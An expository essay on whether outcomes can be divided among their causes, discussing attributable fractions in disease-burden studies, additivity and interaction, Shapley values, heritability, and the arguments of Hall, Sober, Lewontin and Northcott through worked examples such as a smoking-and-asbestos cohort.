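# How Much of an Outcome Is Due to Each Cause: The Additivity Requirement and Shapley Values

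## What the question asks

Causal apportionment is the attempt to divide an outcome among its causes, usually by giving each cause a percentage. Health statistics contain many such percentages. In a typical example, the American College of Cardiology's *GBD 2023* (2026), a news summary for doctors, reports that high systolic blood pressure (the pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts) accounted for 47 per cent of American deaths from ischaemic heart disease in 2023. This disease, in which the arteries supplying the heart muscle narrow or block, killed about 473,000 Americans that year.

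The claim could be a comparison or a division. As a comparison, it means that roughly 223,000 fewer people (47 per cent) would have died of the disease if every American's blood pressure had been at a low-risk level and everything else had stayed the same. As a division, it means that 47 per cent of the 473,000 deaths belong to blood pressure and the other 53 per cent to everything else. The usual wording ("accounted for", "due to", "attributable to") fits both, and most readers probably never have to choose between them.

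The other figures in the same summary show that these percentages cannot be portions of a total. Dietary risks accounted for 39 per cent of the deaths and high LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, for 29 per cent. With blood pressure, that makes 115 per cent. Rounding does not explain the excess. The study behind the summary, *Modifiable Risk Factors and Attributable Ischemic Heart Disease Mortality in US States* (Benziger, Stark and colleagues, 2026), gives 47.2 per cent for blood pressure, 38.6 for diet and 28.5 for LDL cholesterol, which sum to 114.3. Yet all twelve risk factors in the study together account for only 88.7 per cent, and three portions of a total cannot be larger than twelve portions that include them. The percentages can all be true as comparisons, because the effects of the risk factors overlap. Many of the dead had more than one of the three, a poor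 diet does some of its harm by raising blood pressure, and a better diet might have saved some of the same people as lower blood pressure.

### A cohort of 1,000 people

Twelve risk factors are too many to follow by hand. Pearce and Greenland (2022) use an invented example with only two in *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence*, a short history of how epidemiologists came to think about causes that act together. For a cohort (a group that researchers follow over time) of 1,000 people, they give the number who would develop lung cancer within ten years, depending on whether the group smokes and whether it works with asbestos.

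| Cases of lung cancer per 1,000 people | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **No smoking** | 1 | 5 |
| **Smoking** | 10 | 35 |

The four numbers describe four possible histories of the same 1,000 people. Pearce and Greenland assume no confounding, meaning that no hidden difference between people with an exposure and people without it produces the pattern.

An *outcome function* gives the size of the outcome for every combination of the causes. The table is an example. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, with asbestos listed first and smoking second, its entries are f(0,0) = 1, f(1,0) = 5, f(0,1) = 10 and f(1,1) = 35. Most real outcome functions are far too big to write down. For the twelve risk factors of heart disease, the function would have 4,096 entries even if each factor were simply present or absent, and it would need more because factors such as blood pressure can take many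 values.

Researchers measure an effect as a change from a *baseline*, which is a chosen level of each cause. Here the baseline is no smoking and no asbestos. Everyone alive has some blood pressure, so for that cause researchers must pick a low-risk level instead. Pearce and Greenland give gender and ethnicity as examples of variables that have no correct reference group to serve as the baseline.

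The *excess* is the outcome with all the causes present minus the outcome at the baseline. In the table, it is 35 − 1 = 34 cases. The *solo effect* of a cause is the change in the outcome from adding it to the baseline while the other causes stay absent. Its *removal effect* is the change from taking it away while the others stay present.

| | Asbestos | Smoking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 5 − 1 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 13 |
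| Solo effect as a percentage of the 35 cases | 11% | 26% | 37% |
| Removal effect | 35 − 10 = 25 | 35 − 5 = 30 | 55 |
| Removal effect as a percentage of the 35 cases | 71% | 86% | 157% |

The solo effects add up to 13 cases, 21 fewer than the excess. This difference is the *interaction*. In symbols, it is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 35 − 5 − 10 + 1 = 21.

The removal effects, by contrast, add up to 55 cases, more than the 35 there are to remove. (Pearce and Greenland's article prints 61 per cent for asbestos and 147 per cent for the sum, but 25 out of 35 is 71 per cent, which makes the sum 157.) As they point out, such a sum cannot be the effect of removing both exposures. Removing both would prevent 34 cases, or 97 per cent.

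If, as Pearce and Greenland assume, neither exposure ever prevents cancer or interferes with the other's effect, the 35 cases fall into four groups: 1 person who would have fallen ill anyway, 4 for whom asbestos was enough, 9 for whom smoking was enough, and 21 who fell ill only because they had both. Without asbestos, the 4 and the 21 would have stayed well, and without smoking, the 9 and the 21 would have. The surplus arises because the same 21 people are in both counts. With two causes, each removal effect always equals that cause's solo effect plus the interaction, so the two removal effects sum to the excess plus the interaction, here 34 + 21 = 55.

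The interaction of 21 does not have to mean that exactly 21 people needed both exposures, though. Some people might develop cancer from either exposure alone, so adding the second makes no difference to them. Suppose the cohort had 3 such people, along with 24 who need both exposures, 1 who needs only asbestos, 6 who need only smoking and 1 who falls ill regardless. Every number in the first table would be the same, but the interaction of 21 would now be 24 − 3. Pearce and Greenland describe a two-person cohort in which the interaction is zero. One person falls ill from either exposure and the other only from both, yet the average risks are the same as if one were susceptible only to asbestos and the other only to smoking. So the interaction in a population does not reveal how many individuals needed both causes. The removal effects do not have this ambiguity, because 25 fewer people fall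 ill if asbestos is removed and smoking stays, whichever way the cohort is made up.

Interaction also depends on the scale. In the cohort, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10 without asbestos exposure and by 7 with it, so asbestos weakens the effect of smoking when the effect is measured as a ratio. When it is measured in cases, asbestos strengthens the effect, because smoking adds 9 cases without asbestos and 30 with it. Both measures are valid, but dividing the 35 cases among the causes requires counting cases. Pearce and Greenland also report this scale for public health, where the consequences of a decision depend on how many people it makes ill or keeps well.

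### Difference and share

A cause's *share* is the part of the outcome assigned to it, and the shares of all the causes must add up to the whole outcome.

The difference smoking made is the difference between two entries of the outcome function. Smoking adds 30 cases among people who work with asbestos and 9 among people who do not. Both figures are correct because they come from different pairs of entries. The question "how many cases did smoking cause?" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the people work with asbestos.

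Asking what share of the cases is due to smoking means dividing up a single entry in the table, the 35. If the four groups are as Pearce and Greenland suppose, 1 case is due to the background, 4 to asbestos and 9 to smoking. The other 21 people would each have stayed well if either exposure had been absent, so their cases could be assigned to smoking, to asbestos or partly to each. Depending on the division, smoking's share ranges from 26 to 86 per cent and asbestos's from 11 to 71 per cent. Every such division adds up to 100 per cent with the background case included, and the table's entries do not favour one over another.

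Knowing the biological mechanism does not necessarily settle how much of an outcome is due to each cause. Pearce and Greenland describe a possible mechanism in which smoking acts at an early stage of the cancer and asbestos at a later one. Someone might smoke from age 18 to 20, work with asbestos from 45 to 65, and develop cancer because of both, though the two were never in the body at the same time. This mechanism adds the order of events and the role of each exposure to what the table shows, but the cancer still needed both, and there is no obvious reason to attribute more or less of it to the earlier exposure than to the later one.

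The trouble never arises when each cause changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the other causes are doing, a condition called *additivity*. The example would meet this condition if the 35 were 14, which is the number Pearce and Greenland get by adding the two solo effects to the background. The removal effect of asbestos would then be 14 − 10 = 4 and that of smoking 14 − 5 = 9, the same as their solo effects. The interaction would be zero, and the background and the two effects would add up to the whole, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Under additivity, a person who asks for a share and a person who asks for a difference get the same number, which may be why people so easily use one phrase for both.

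### Why the question comes up in the study of disease burden

The heart disease figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people worldwide lose to different diseases and risks. The study began in 1991, and its first results, published in 1993, covered 106 conditions and 10 risk factors (Bhutta 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, has hosted it since 2010. The latest round covers 375 diseases and injuries, 88 risk factors, and 204 countries and territories (Hay, Ong and colleagues 2025, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*).

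The study measures deaths and illness on one scale, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. A DALY total is the sum of years of life lost and years lived with disability. Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the standard life expectancy at the age of death, so one death at an age when people can expect 30 more years counts as 30. Years lived with disability are the number of people with a condition multiplied by a weight for its severity, so 100 people who live for a year with a condition of weight 0.2 count as 20. These two invented cases add up to 50 DALYs.

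The study divides a country's total ill health both by disease and by risk factor. For each risk factor, it estimates the burden attributable to exposure above a baseline called the "theoretical minimum risk exposure level". Hay and colleagues conclude that almost half of the world's disease burden is attributable to modifiable risk factors, and they offer the results as a guide to which policies and interventions would do most good. A health minister may well read a risk factor's percentage as the gain from removing it. The minister may also read it as that factor's share of the problem and set budgets to match, in which case the shares need to add up.

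Interaction also occurs within the DALY. When one person has two conditions, Hay and colleagues multiply the shares of full health that each condition would leave, instead of adding the severity weights. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore leave the person with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of full health, a loss of 0.44, whereas adding the weights would give a loss of 0.5. The interaction is −0.06. Curing only the first condition restores 0.14 and curing only the second restores 0.24, so this time the removal effects sum to 0.38, less than the total loss of 0.44.

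Philosophers took up the matter in the volume *Measuring the Global Burden of Disease*. In his chapter, *Causal Attribution, Counterfactuals and Disease Interventions*, Woodward (2019) argues for explicit models of how diseases and causes of death affect one another, in a framework that includes what would happen if somebody intervened. He is asking for a better answer to the difference question. Ned Hall, in his chapter, criticizes the share question itself. Hall thinks causal language tempts people to assume that for any quantity, such as the years of life lost in a community, there must be an amount due to each cause.

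Hall holds that there is an amount of an outcome due to each cause only when the causes act additively, and that they almost never do. The philosopher Elliott Sober asks instead whether the causes contribute in a common currency. Epidemiologists mostly work with attributable fractions, which are removal effects written as percentages and so need not sum to 100. Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint product, always sum to the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, counts this in their favour, but Hall thinks it doesn't help. Other philosophers say that causation itself comes in degrees, so one thing can be more of a cause of a death than another even if nobody can divide the death between them.

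## The case that only additive causes have shares

In *Causal Contribution* (2020), a chapter of *Measuring the Global Burden of Disease*, Ned Hall argues that people who discuss the burden of disease should reject the question of each cause's share as meaningless unless the causes act additively. He closes by saying that we meet additive structures "rarely, but not never", and that when we do, causal contribution "has a useful role to play in describing what we have found". McNicoll, Desai and colleagues quote these lines in their review of the volume, *Nir Eyal et al. (Eds.) Measuring the Global Burden of Disease* (2021), and call the conclusion unhelpful for the Global Burden of Disease study.

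Calling these shares "meaningless" is a stronger claim than calling them hard to measure. The data for the invented cohort of smokers and asbestos workers are complete, but 21 of its 35 cases could be attributed to either exposure. If Hall is right, no further research could settle how to divide them, because there is no correct division to discover.

### What additivity requires

Suppose two taps run into an empty tub, one supplying 70 litres and the other 30. Few people would hesitate to say that 70 per cent of the water is due to the first tap. If someone shuts the second tap, the first still supplies 70 litres. If someone shuts the first, the tub loses exactly those 70, and it makes no difference which tap opens first. (Sober would give another reason for the easy answer, namely that both taps supply water.)

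For a set S of causes, let the excess v(S) be the outcome with the causes in S present and the rest at their baseline, minus the outcome with every cause at its baseline. For the tub, v is 70 for the first tap alone, 30 for the second alone and 100 for both. For the cohort, v is 4 for asbestos alone, 9 for smoking alone and 34 for both. The solo effect of a cause i is v({i}).

The causes are additive if, for every set S,

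v(S) = the sum of v({i}) over all the causes i in S.

Additivity is a strict condition because it must hold for every set of causes. If the twelve risk factors for heart disease were additive, we could use the baseline and the twelve solo effects to calculate the other 4,083 of the 4,096 entries in their outcome function.

Two other conditions turn out to be equivalent to this one. One is that each cause adds the same amount whatever else is present, so that v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the same number for every set S that leaves i out. The other is about order. Imagine introducing the causes one at a time and crediting each with the change that follows. The condition is that every order gives the same split. The proof takes three steps:

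1. *Additivity implies constant amounts.* If v(S) is the sum of the solo effects of the members of S, then bringing in i lengthens the sum by one term, v({i}). So v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v({i}), whatever S is.
2. *Constant amounts imply that order makes no difference.* In any order, cause i arrives when some set S of other causes is already there, and its credit is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). If this number is the same for every S, the credit of i is the same in every order.
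3. *If order makes no difference, the causes are additive.* In an order that starts with i, the credit of i is v({i}). Since all orders agree, it is v({i}) in all of them. Now take any set S and introduce its members before the other causes. When the last member has arrived, the credits so far add up to v(S), and each of them is a solo effect.

In the cohort, introducing smoking first attributes 9 cases to smoking and 25 to asbestos. Introducing asbestos first attributes 30 to smoking and 4 to asbestos. Both splits add up to the excess of 34 cases, and the table gives no basis for choosing either order.

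Causes can have additive effects on a total without each case in the total having its own cause. In the invented cohort of two people, one falls ill from either exposure and the other only from both. Each exposure adds one case whether or not the other is present, so by the definition above one case is due to asbestos and one to smoking. But neither person is ill because of asbestos rather than smoking. The shares divide the number of cases, and neither share corresponds to a particular patient.

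### Totals that happen to add up

With two causes, additivity can be tested by comparing the sum of the removal effects with the excess. The sum equals the excess plus the interaction, so the two match only when the interaction is zero. With three causes this test fails, because interactions can cancel. Suppose that A, B and C have solo effects of 9, 6 and 4. A and B together produce 2 more than the sum of their solo effects (a pairwise interaction of +2), and all three together produce 1 less than the sum of the solo effects and that pairwise interaction (a three-way interaction of −1).

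| Causes present | Excess |
|---|---|
| A | 9 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 17 |
| A and C | 13 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 20 |

The removal effects are 20 − 10 = 10 for A, 20 − 13 = 7 for B and 20 − 17 = 3 for C. They sum to 20, exactly the excess, and as percentages they are 50, 35 and 15. The causes are still not additive, because A adds 9 on its own, 11 when only B is present and 10 when B and C both are. Adding the percentages for A and B suggests that removing both would prevent 85 per cent of the harm, or 17 units, but it would prevent 16.

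The removal effects sum to the excess only because the interactions they count more than once cancel out. The sum counts the pairwise interaction twice, once for A and once for B, and the three-way interaction three times, which adds one extra +2 and two extra −1s. Solo effects can also sum to the excess when causes are not additive. If the three-way interaction were −2, for example, both the excess and the sum of the solo effects would be 19. So percentages that sum to exactly 100 do not show that causes are additive, although percentages that sum to well over 100, like those for heart disease, show that they are not.

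### The rectangle

A rectangle 6 metres long and 5 metres wide has an area of 30 square metres. If the baseline for each side is zero, neither the length nor the width alone produces any area, so both solo effects are 0. Both removal effects are 30, and the whole area is due to the interaction between length and width.

Splitting a rectangle's area equally between its length and width attributes half the area to the length in a rectangle of 10 metres by 3, and also in a strip of 300 metres by 10 centimetres. The half comes from the fact that rectangles have two dimensions, so it carries no information about a particular rectangle. It also doesn't let us predict what happens when a cause is removed. From the first tap's 70 per cent share of the water in the tub, we could predict that shutting it would leave 30 litres, but taking away a rectangle's length does not leave half its area.

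John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that when an effect needs both of two conditions, it is "unmeaning" to say how much of it each one produced. He compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does most of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. He was answering writers, including Adam Smith, who held that nature does more of the work in farming than in manufacturing. Mill thought people made this mistake because they pay rent for land and so supposed that nature was doing more for them there. Land has a price, he said, only because its quantity is limited.

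As with the rectangle, the water in a bucket sometimes can't be divided among its causes. *Discourse All the Way Down*, a post on a University of Alabama blog, quotes a passage in which the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling has two people fill a 100-gallon bucket with separate hoses, 70 gallons from one and 30 from the other. She then has one person supply the hose and the other bring the bucket. Scher (2011), reviewing Evelyn Fox Keller's *The Mirage of a Space Between Nature and Nurture*, reports a similar pair of cases. Two people who bring 40 and 60 per cent of the water have shares, but if one turns on the tap and the other holds the hose over the bucket, nobody can say how much of the water is due to each. The outcome is a volume of water in every version, so whether the causes have shares depends on how they combine, not on the kind of thing they produce.

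These writers had heredity and environment in mind, as did the psychologist Donald Hebb. In 1958 he compared asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence with asking how much the width of a field contributes to its area. Hebb treated such percentages as predictions, arguing that if 80 per cent of intelligence were due to heredity, a man who had never had the chance to learn a language would keep 80 per cent of his problem-solving ability.

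Tredoux (2019), in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*, quotes Hebb's rectangle analogy to attack it. For a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4, Tredoux says that the longer side contributes more, because 4/12 is greater than 3/12. These fractions leave 5/12 of the area unassigned, so they are not shares. Tredoux's better argument is that the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the sides, so the sides are additive on that scale.

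The logarithms of the sides do add up to the logarithm of the area, but the baseline then depends on the unit of measurement. A logarithm is zero when the side measures 1, which could mean one metre or one kilometre. The longer side accounts for 56 per cent of the logarithm of the area in metres, 51 per cent in centimetres, and 49 per cent in kilometres, which is less than the shorter side's share. Besides, farmers want to know about hectares and health ministers about deaths, not their logarithms.

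Tredoux has a stronger argument that differences among many rectangles can be due to one side. If they all have the same width, only length explains why some are larger. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a textbook figure, combines this point with Hebb's. One group of rectangles can differ mostly because of length and another mostly because of width, but it is "senseless" to say that a given rectangle's area results more from one side.

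### Dividing the interaction by a rule

The strongest argument for Hall's thesis is that if a share is a fact about causes, then what would happen under each combination of the causes should be enough to determine it. This is enough for additive causes, because a cause's solo effect, its removal effect and its credit in every order of adding the causes are all the same number. When causes are not additive, these numbers differ, and somebody has to choose among them.

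Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, make such a choice openly. They consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. The risks, from data published in 1986, were 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.67 with asbestos alone, 0.95 with smoking alone and 4.51 with both. Luo and colleagues assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. The worker's causal type is unknown, so they set a rule for each type and average over the types. If only one exposure made a difference, it bears all the responsibility. If both were needed, or either would have been enough, each bears half. On average, smoking then bears 51.77 per cent of the responsibility, asbestos 45.57 per cent and the background 2.66 per cent.

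The decimals come from the data, but the nearly even split comes mostly from the rule. The interaction is 3.01 percentage points, two thirds of the whole risk. Giving all of it to smoking would raise smoking's share to 85 per cent, and giving all of it to asbestos would lower smoking's share to 18. Luo and colleagues defend the equal split as symmetrical and fair, and they expect the people who apply the method to fix the rule in advance from the legal or practical context. Fairness may be a good reason for a court to divide damages equally, but it is not evidence about what the exposures did in the worker's lungs. (For two causes, the rule gives the same figures as a Shapley value, which Hall says is no refuge.)

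Other institutions use other rules. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 case, *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which the UK Supreme Court held workplace asbestos exposure fully responsible for a cancer, although the exposure had raised the risk by only about 18 per cent. Advertisers commonly credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked.

Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, reaches a milder conclusion than Hall. Weitze considers two causes in an idealised setting where the researcher knows what would have happened under every combination, and finds that how to divide the outcome between them is still ambiguous. On Weitze's account, an acceptable division must give each cause its individual effect but may split the joint effects in any way. Each cause therefore has a range of possible amounts, which shrinks to a single point only when there are no joint effects. This is close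 to a formal version of Hall's thesis, but Weitze recommends reporting the range instead of dropping the question. For the cohort, each range would run from the exposure's solo effect to its removal effect.

Hall could reply that each end of the range answers a different question about differences, and that no number in between is truer than another. That seems right for the cohort but is less convincing when the interaction is tiny. If the taps had an interaction of a hundredth of a litre, it would be odd to call the question of their shares meaningless when it made sense with no interaction. Weitze's ranges handle such cases well, and they were narrow in a re-analysis of an experiment on early-childhood programmes. A defender of Hall would have to say that roughly additive causes have rough shares, which is reasonable but makes the boundary between causes with and without shares less sharp.

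Weitze also counts indirect effects as joint effects. Suppose that a poor diet directly causes 2 deaths, that high blood pressure causes 3 whatever people eat, and that in this population only a poor diet causes high blood pressure. The number of deaths is an additive function of diet and blood pressure. But without the poor diet none of the 5 people would have died, so the 3 deaths could be attributed either to the diet or to the blood pressure it produced. Additive causes therefore have shares only if none of them causes another.

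### Mill's composition of causes

The idea that some causes add up and others do not is much older than the dispute over disease burden. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of a logic book first published in 1843, Mill used the title phrase for every case in which the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects. His main example is a body that one force drives north and another drives east. Each force moves the body as far in its own direction as it would have alone, and the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other, in either order. In such cases, Mill says, the law for each cause acting alone also gives "the part due to that cause" when the causes act together.

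Mill contrasted this with chemistry, where water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. There, he writes in a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, the separate effects "cease entirely" and something that follows different laws replaces them. He added that additive causes are often harder to study by experiment, because their effects merge into one total. If a tub holds 100 litres, you cannot tell from the total that 70 came from the first tap.

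Mill treats composition as the general rule and its failure as "special and exceptional", while Hall says that additivity almost never holds. Much of this conflict arises because they have different quantities in mind. Mill was thinking of properties such as weight, which every object keeps in every combination. Hall is concerned with outcomes such as the years of life lost in a community. Forces can add even when their results do not. If a heavy box needs a push of 15 units to overcome friction, two people who each push with 10 units will move it together, but neither would move it alone. The distance it travels is therefore not the sum of the distances each person would move it alone, which are both zero. Finding out how often the outcomes people care about are additive requires evidence.

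Even one of Mill's own examples is only approximately additive. A stream runs into a reservoir at one end while a drain empties it at the other, and Mill says that each produces the same amount of effect as if it had acted separately. He admits in a footnote that, for simplicity, he ignores the fact that the drain runs more slowly when the reservoir holds less water, because the pressure is lower. The amount the drain removes therefore depends on how much the stream has brought in.

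The reservoir also shows that additive amounts do not always make sensible percentages. If the stream brings in 100 litres and the drain takes out 40, then 60 litres remain. If we ignore the pressure, the amounts due to each cause are clearly +100 and −40 litres, but as shares of the 60 litres they are 167 per cent and −67 per cent.

### Shares and the choice of baseline

Even when causes are additive, their shares depend on the baseline from which the change is measured. Suppose the first tap runs at 7 litres a minute and the second at 3, and both have been open for ten minutes. Measured from an empty tub, 70 per cent of the water is due to the first tap. Now suppose that on most days the first tap is open for nine minutes and the second for one, so the tub usually gets 66 litres. Today it has 34 more. The first tap's extra minute supplied 7 of those litres, or 21 per cent, and the second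 tap's nine extra minutes supplied 27, or 79 per cent.

The taps are additive under both baselines, and the plumbing is the same. Blood pressure has no zero level that seems as natural a baseline as an empty tub, so the share of deaths due to high blood pressure would depend on which level is chosen as low-risk, even if the risk factors for heart disease were perfectly additive.

Hall can accept all this, since an effect is also a change from a baseline. But additivity determines the shares only after someone has chosen a baseline, and two people who choose different ones can correctly report 70 and 21 per cent for the same tap.

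## The case that causes need a common currency

Physicists can say how much of a particle's acceleration is due to gravity and how much to electricity, but biologists cannot say how much of a girl's height is due to her genes and how much to her environment. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), Elliott Sober asked why. His answer is that gravity and electricity both work by exerting force, whereas genes and environments have no such common currency. Hall would answer instead that the forces add and that genes and environments do not. Sober holds that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cause to have a share. The taps have both a common currency and additive effects, since both supply water, and the sides of the rectangle have neither, so choosing between the two conditions requires a case that meets one and fails the other.

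### Dividing the variation instead of the height

Sober drew on *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974), which criticizes a method biologists were already using to get around this problem. Lewontin, a geneticist, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, the number each man lays measures his contribution. If one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of brick and mortar. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment. Scientists had therefore asked instead how much of the *differences* in height within a population is associated with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment.

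Their tool was the analysis of variance, a statistical method that R. A. Fisher introduced in 1918. For an individual of height Y in a population with mean height μ, it splits the deviation from the mean into four parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

G is the average height of people with the same genes, and E is the average height of people in the same environment. GE is the part of the deviation that people with the same genes and environment share and that G and E do not cover. The last term, e, is individual noise. The variance of a population is the average squared deviation from its mean, and the method divides it into a genetic part, an environmental part and an interaction part. The *heritability* is the genetic part as a proportion of the total variance.

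*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) describes two hypothetical populations of plants. Each has two genotypes and three environments, and all six combinations are equally common. The populations differ only in how the second genotype responds to the environment.

| Height of the plants | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
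|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1, both populations | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Genotype 2, additive population | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Genotype 2, interacting population | 27 | 20 | 13 |

In the additive population, the variance is 41.7, of which 25 is genetic and 16.7 environmental, so the heritability is 60 per cent. Lu and Bourrat argue that this figure has a causal meaning because it measures how much eliminating the genetic differences would reduce the variance. If every plant had the same genotype, whichever it was, the variance would fall by 25, or 60 per cent.

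In the interacting population, the variance is 49.7. The genetic part is still 25, but the environmental part is only 0.7 and the interaction part is 24. A grower can learn very little from the heritability of 50 per cent. If all the plants grew in environment 1, half would reach a height of 5 and half a height of 27, and the variance would rise to 121. In environment 2 it would be 25, and in environment 3 it would be 1. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had explained genetic variance as the variation that would remain if the environment were held constant. Lewontin called this an error because the variation that remains depends on which environment everyone gets, and removing a source of variation can even increase the total, as it does here in environment 1.

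Lewontin concluded that the apparent separation of causes is an illusion, because the size of the environmental part depends on which genes are common, and the size of the genetic part depends on which environments are common. He wanted biologists to study *norms of reaction* instead. A genotype's norm of reaction lists the result it would produce in each environment, so the norms of all the genotypes together form an outcome function. He accepted that if the norms are parallel, as in the additive population, the analysis of variance does estimate how genes and environment affect the trait.

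A small interaction in the data does not show that the exception applies, since norms of reaction can be almost parallel in the environments a researcher samples and cross outside them. Lewontin also plotted old measurements of how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed.

### Corn plants

Even when effects are additive, the percentages depend on the mix of genes and environments in the population. Sober illustrated this with a table of corn plants, which *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott 2006) adapts as follows.

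| Height in cm | SuperGro fertiliser | FastGro fertiliser | Green fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expensive strain** | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| **Normal strain** | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| **Cheap strain** | 135 | 105 | 75 |

Moving up one strain always adds 5 centimetres, and moving up one fertiliser always adds 30. If all nine combinations are equally common, the variance due to strain is 16.7 and the variance due to fertiliser is 600, so genes account for 3 per cent of the variance. If the farmer instead puts FastGro on 98 per cent of the plots of each strain and each of the other fertilisers on 1 per cent, the variance due to fertiliser falls to 18 and genes account for 48 per cent. If every plot gets FastGro, genes account for all of the variance.

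An Expensive plant on SuperGro is 145 centimetres tall in both of the first two populations, with the same genes and the same soil. The change from 3 to 48 per cent comes entirely from other plants, which did not affect how this one grew. The analysis of variance therefore cannot measure how much of this plant's height is due to its strain, which is the question Sober wanted to understand for a single plant or person.

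### A particle and a girl

Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed to an outcome from how much difference it made. For a particle, the two amounts are equal. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate it at 6 metres per second squared and electricity alone at 4, in the same direction. Together they accelerate it at 10. Gravity contributed 6, and without gravity the particle's acceleration would be 6 lower. The particle's mass and charge and the fields around it determine both amounts, whatever other particles are doing.

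In *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, Deaven describes how Sober would find out whether genes or environment made more difference to the height of Jane, a girl in one of Sober's papers. Sober would ask how tall Jane would have been with different genes in the same environment, and how tall with the same genes in a different environment. The cause whose change would have altered her height more is the more powerful influence.

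This comparison needs a particular set of other genes and a particular other environment, and nothing about Jane determines which to use. It is natural to take them from her own population. Suppose she is 165 centimetres tall, and imagine her in two populations with different genes and environments (the numbers are invented).

| | Jane's height with the other genes | Jane's height in the other environment | Bigger difference |
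|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 155 | 160 | Genes (10 cm against 5) |
| Population 2 | 162 | 150 | Environment (15 cm against 3) |

Jane has the same cells and the same childhood in both rows, but how much difference her genes made depends on the alternative they are compared with. According to Sober, the question of how much her genes *contributed* to her 165 centimetres has no answer in either row, because genes and environment do not each supply some of the height.

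The two questions can also have different answers when the contribution is clear. In another of Sober's examples, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, and Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot did all the killing, yet Moriarty would have died without it. Northcott replies that both judgements are about differences, since the shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting and none compared with Watson shooting. Sober had concluded that different sciences understand the problem of apportioning responsibility differently, but Northcott thinks one definition covers both physics and biology. He defines the effect of a cause as the outcome with it minus the outcome under some specified alternative, with the background conditions kept appropriately constant. Physicists rarely need to specify the alternative because it is so obviously the absence of the force.

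Northcott's definition and Sober's test both handle differences well, and neither requires additivity. Deaven applies Sober's test to prairie dogs whose males leave the colony, perhaps to avoid inbreeding and perhaps to find food, and points out that the comparison works even if the two influences interact. The cohort of smokers and asbestos workers shows why. Smoking's effect is 5 cases larger than that of asbestos whether we compare solo effects (9 against 4) or removal effects (30 against 25), because the interaction adds the same 21 cases to both. With two causes and fixed alternatives, the ranking is therefore the same either way, even when no shares exist, but with three or more causes it can change.

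### Height particles and the cannon

Sober illustrates a real contribution with an imaginary case in which genes and environment both make Jane grow by sending her "height particles", and her height depends on how many arrive. If 30 come from her genes and 20 from her environment, her genes have contributed 60 per cent. We could work this out by counting the particles that reach Jane, without looking at other people. Real genes and environments do not work this way, because a gene that regulates growth and a glass of milk do not supply amounts of the same thing.

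It might seem that the difficulty is only that growth is complicated and biologists don't yet understand it. Sober's cannon is an answer to that. The distance a cannonball travels depends on its muzzle velocity and the angle of the barrel. On flat ground and without air resistance, the range is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the muzzle velocity, θ the angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, the ball lands about 1,020 metres away. There is nothing more to learn about how the two causes combine, but no number of those metres is due to the velocity and no number to the angle.

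A gunner can still ask how much a change in velocity or angle would shorten the range, and the answers vary as they did for Jane. Reducing the velocity to 90 metres per second would shorten the range by 194 metres, while lowering the barrel to 40 degrees would shorten it by only 15. But reducing the velocity to 99 would shorten it by 20 metres, and lowering the barrel to 30 degrees would shorten it by 137.

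Hall can agree that we can't divide the cannonball's range between its velocity and its angle, because the range is a product, like the area of a rectangle, and a ball with no velocity goes nowhere at any angle. Sober explains the failure differently. He conjectures that we can ask how much a cause contributes only if the causes are "commensurable in the way they produce their effects", meaning that they act in units we can compare. The idea has had some influence, and philosophers have also complained that natural selection, migration and other evolutionary "forces" lack a common currency.

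### A dog in the wind

Northcott (2005) argues against the conjecture with two examples in *Comparing apples with oranges*. In one, a man calls his small dog, and as it starts back, a huge gust blows it towards him. The call works through the dog's brain and the wind pushes on its body, so we cannot sensibly equate a unit of call with a unit of gust. But we can easily compare their effects. If the call brings the dog 10 metres closer and the gust 4, and neither changes the other's effect, 71 per cent of the 14 metres is due to the call.

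This counts against Sober's condition and supports Hall's, because the effects are additive and the shares exist without a common currency. Sober could reply that metres are the currency, since both causes move the dog. But then any two causes with additive effects on the same quantity would have a common currency, and Sober's condition would no longer be an alternative to Hall's. Northcott raises a similar doubt about physics. Gravity and electricity supposedly share the currency of force, but he wonders whether anyone can measure force except through a common effect such as acceleration.

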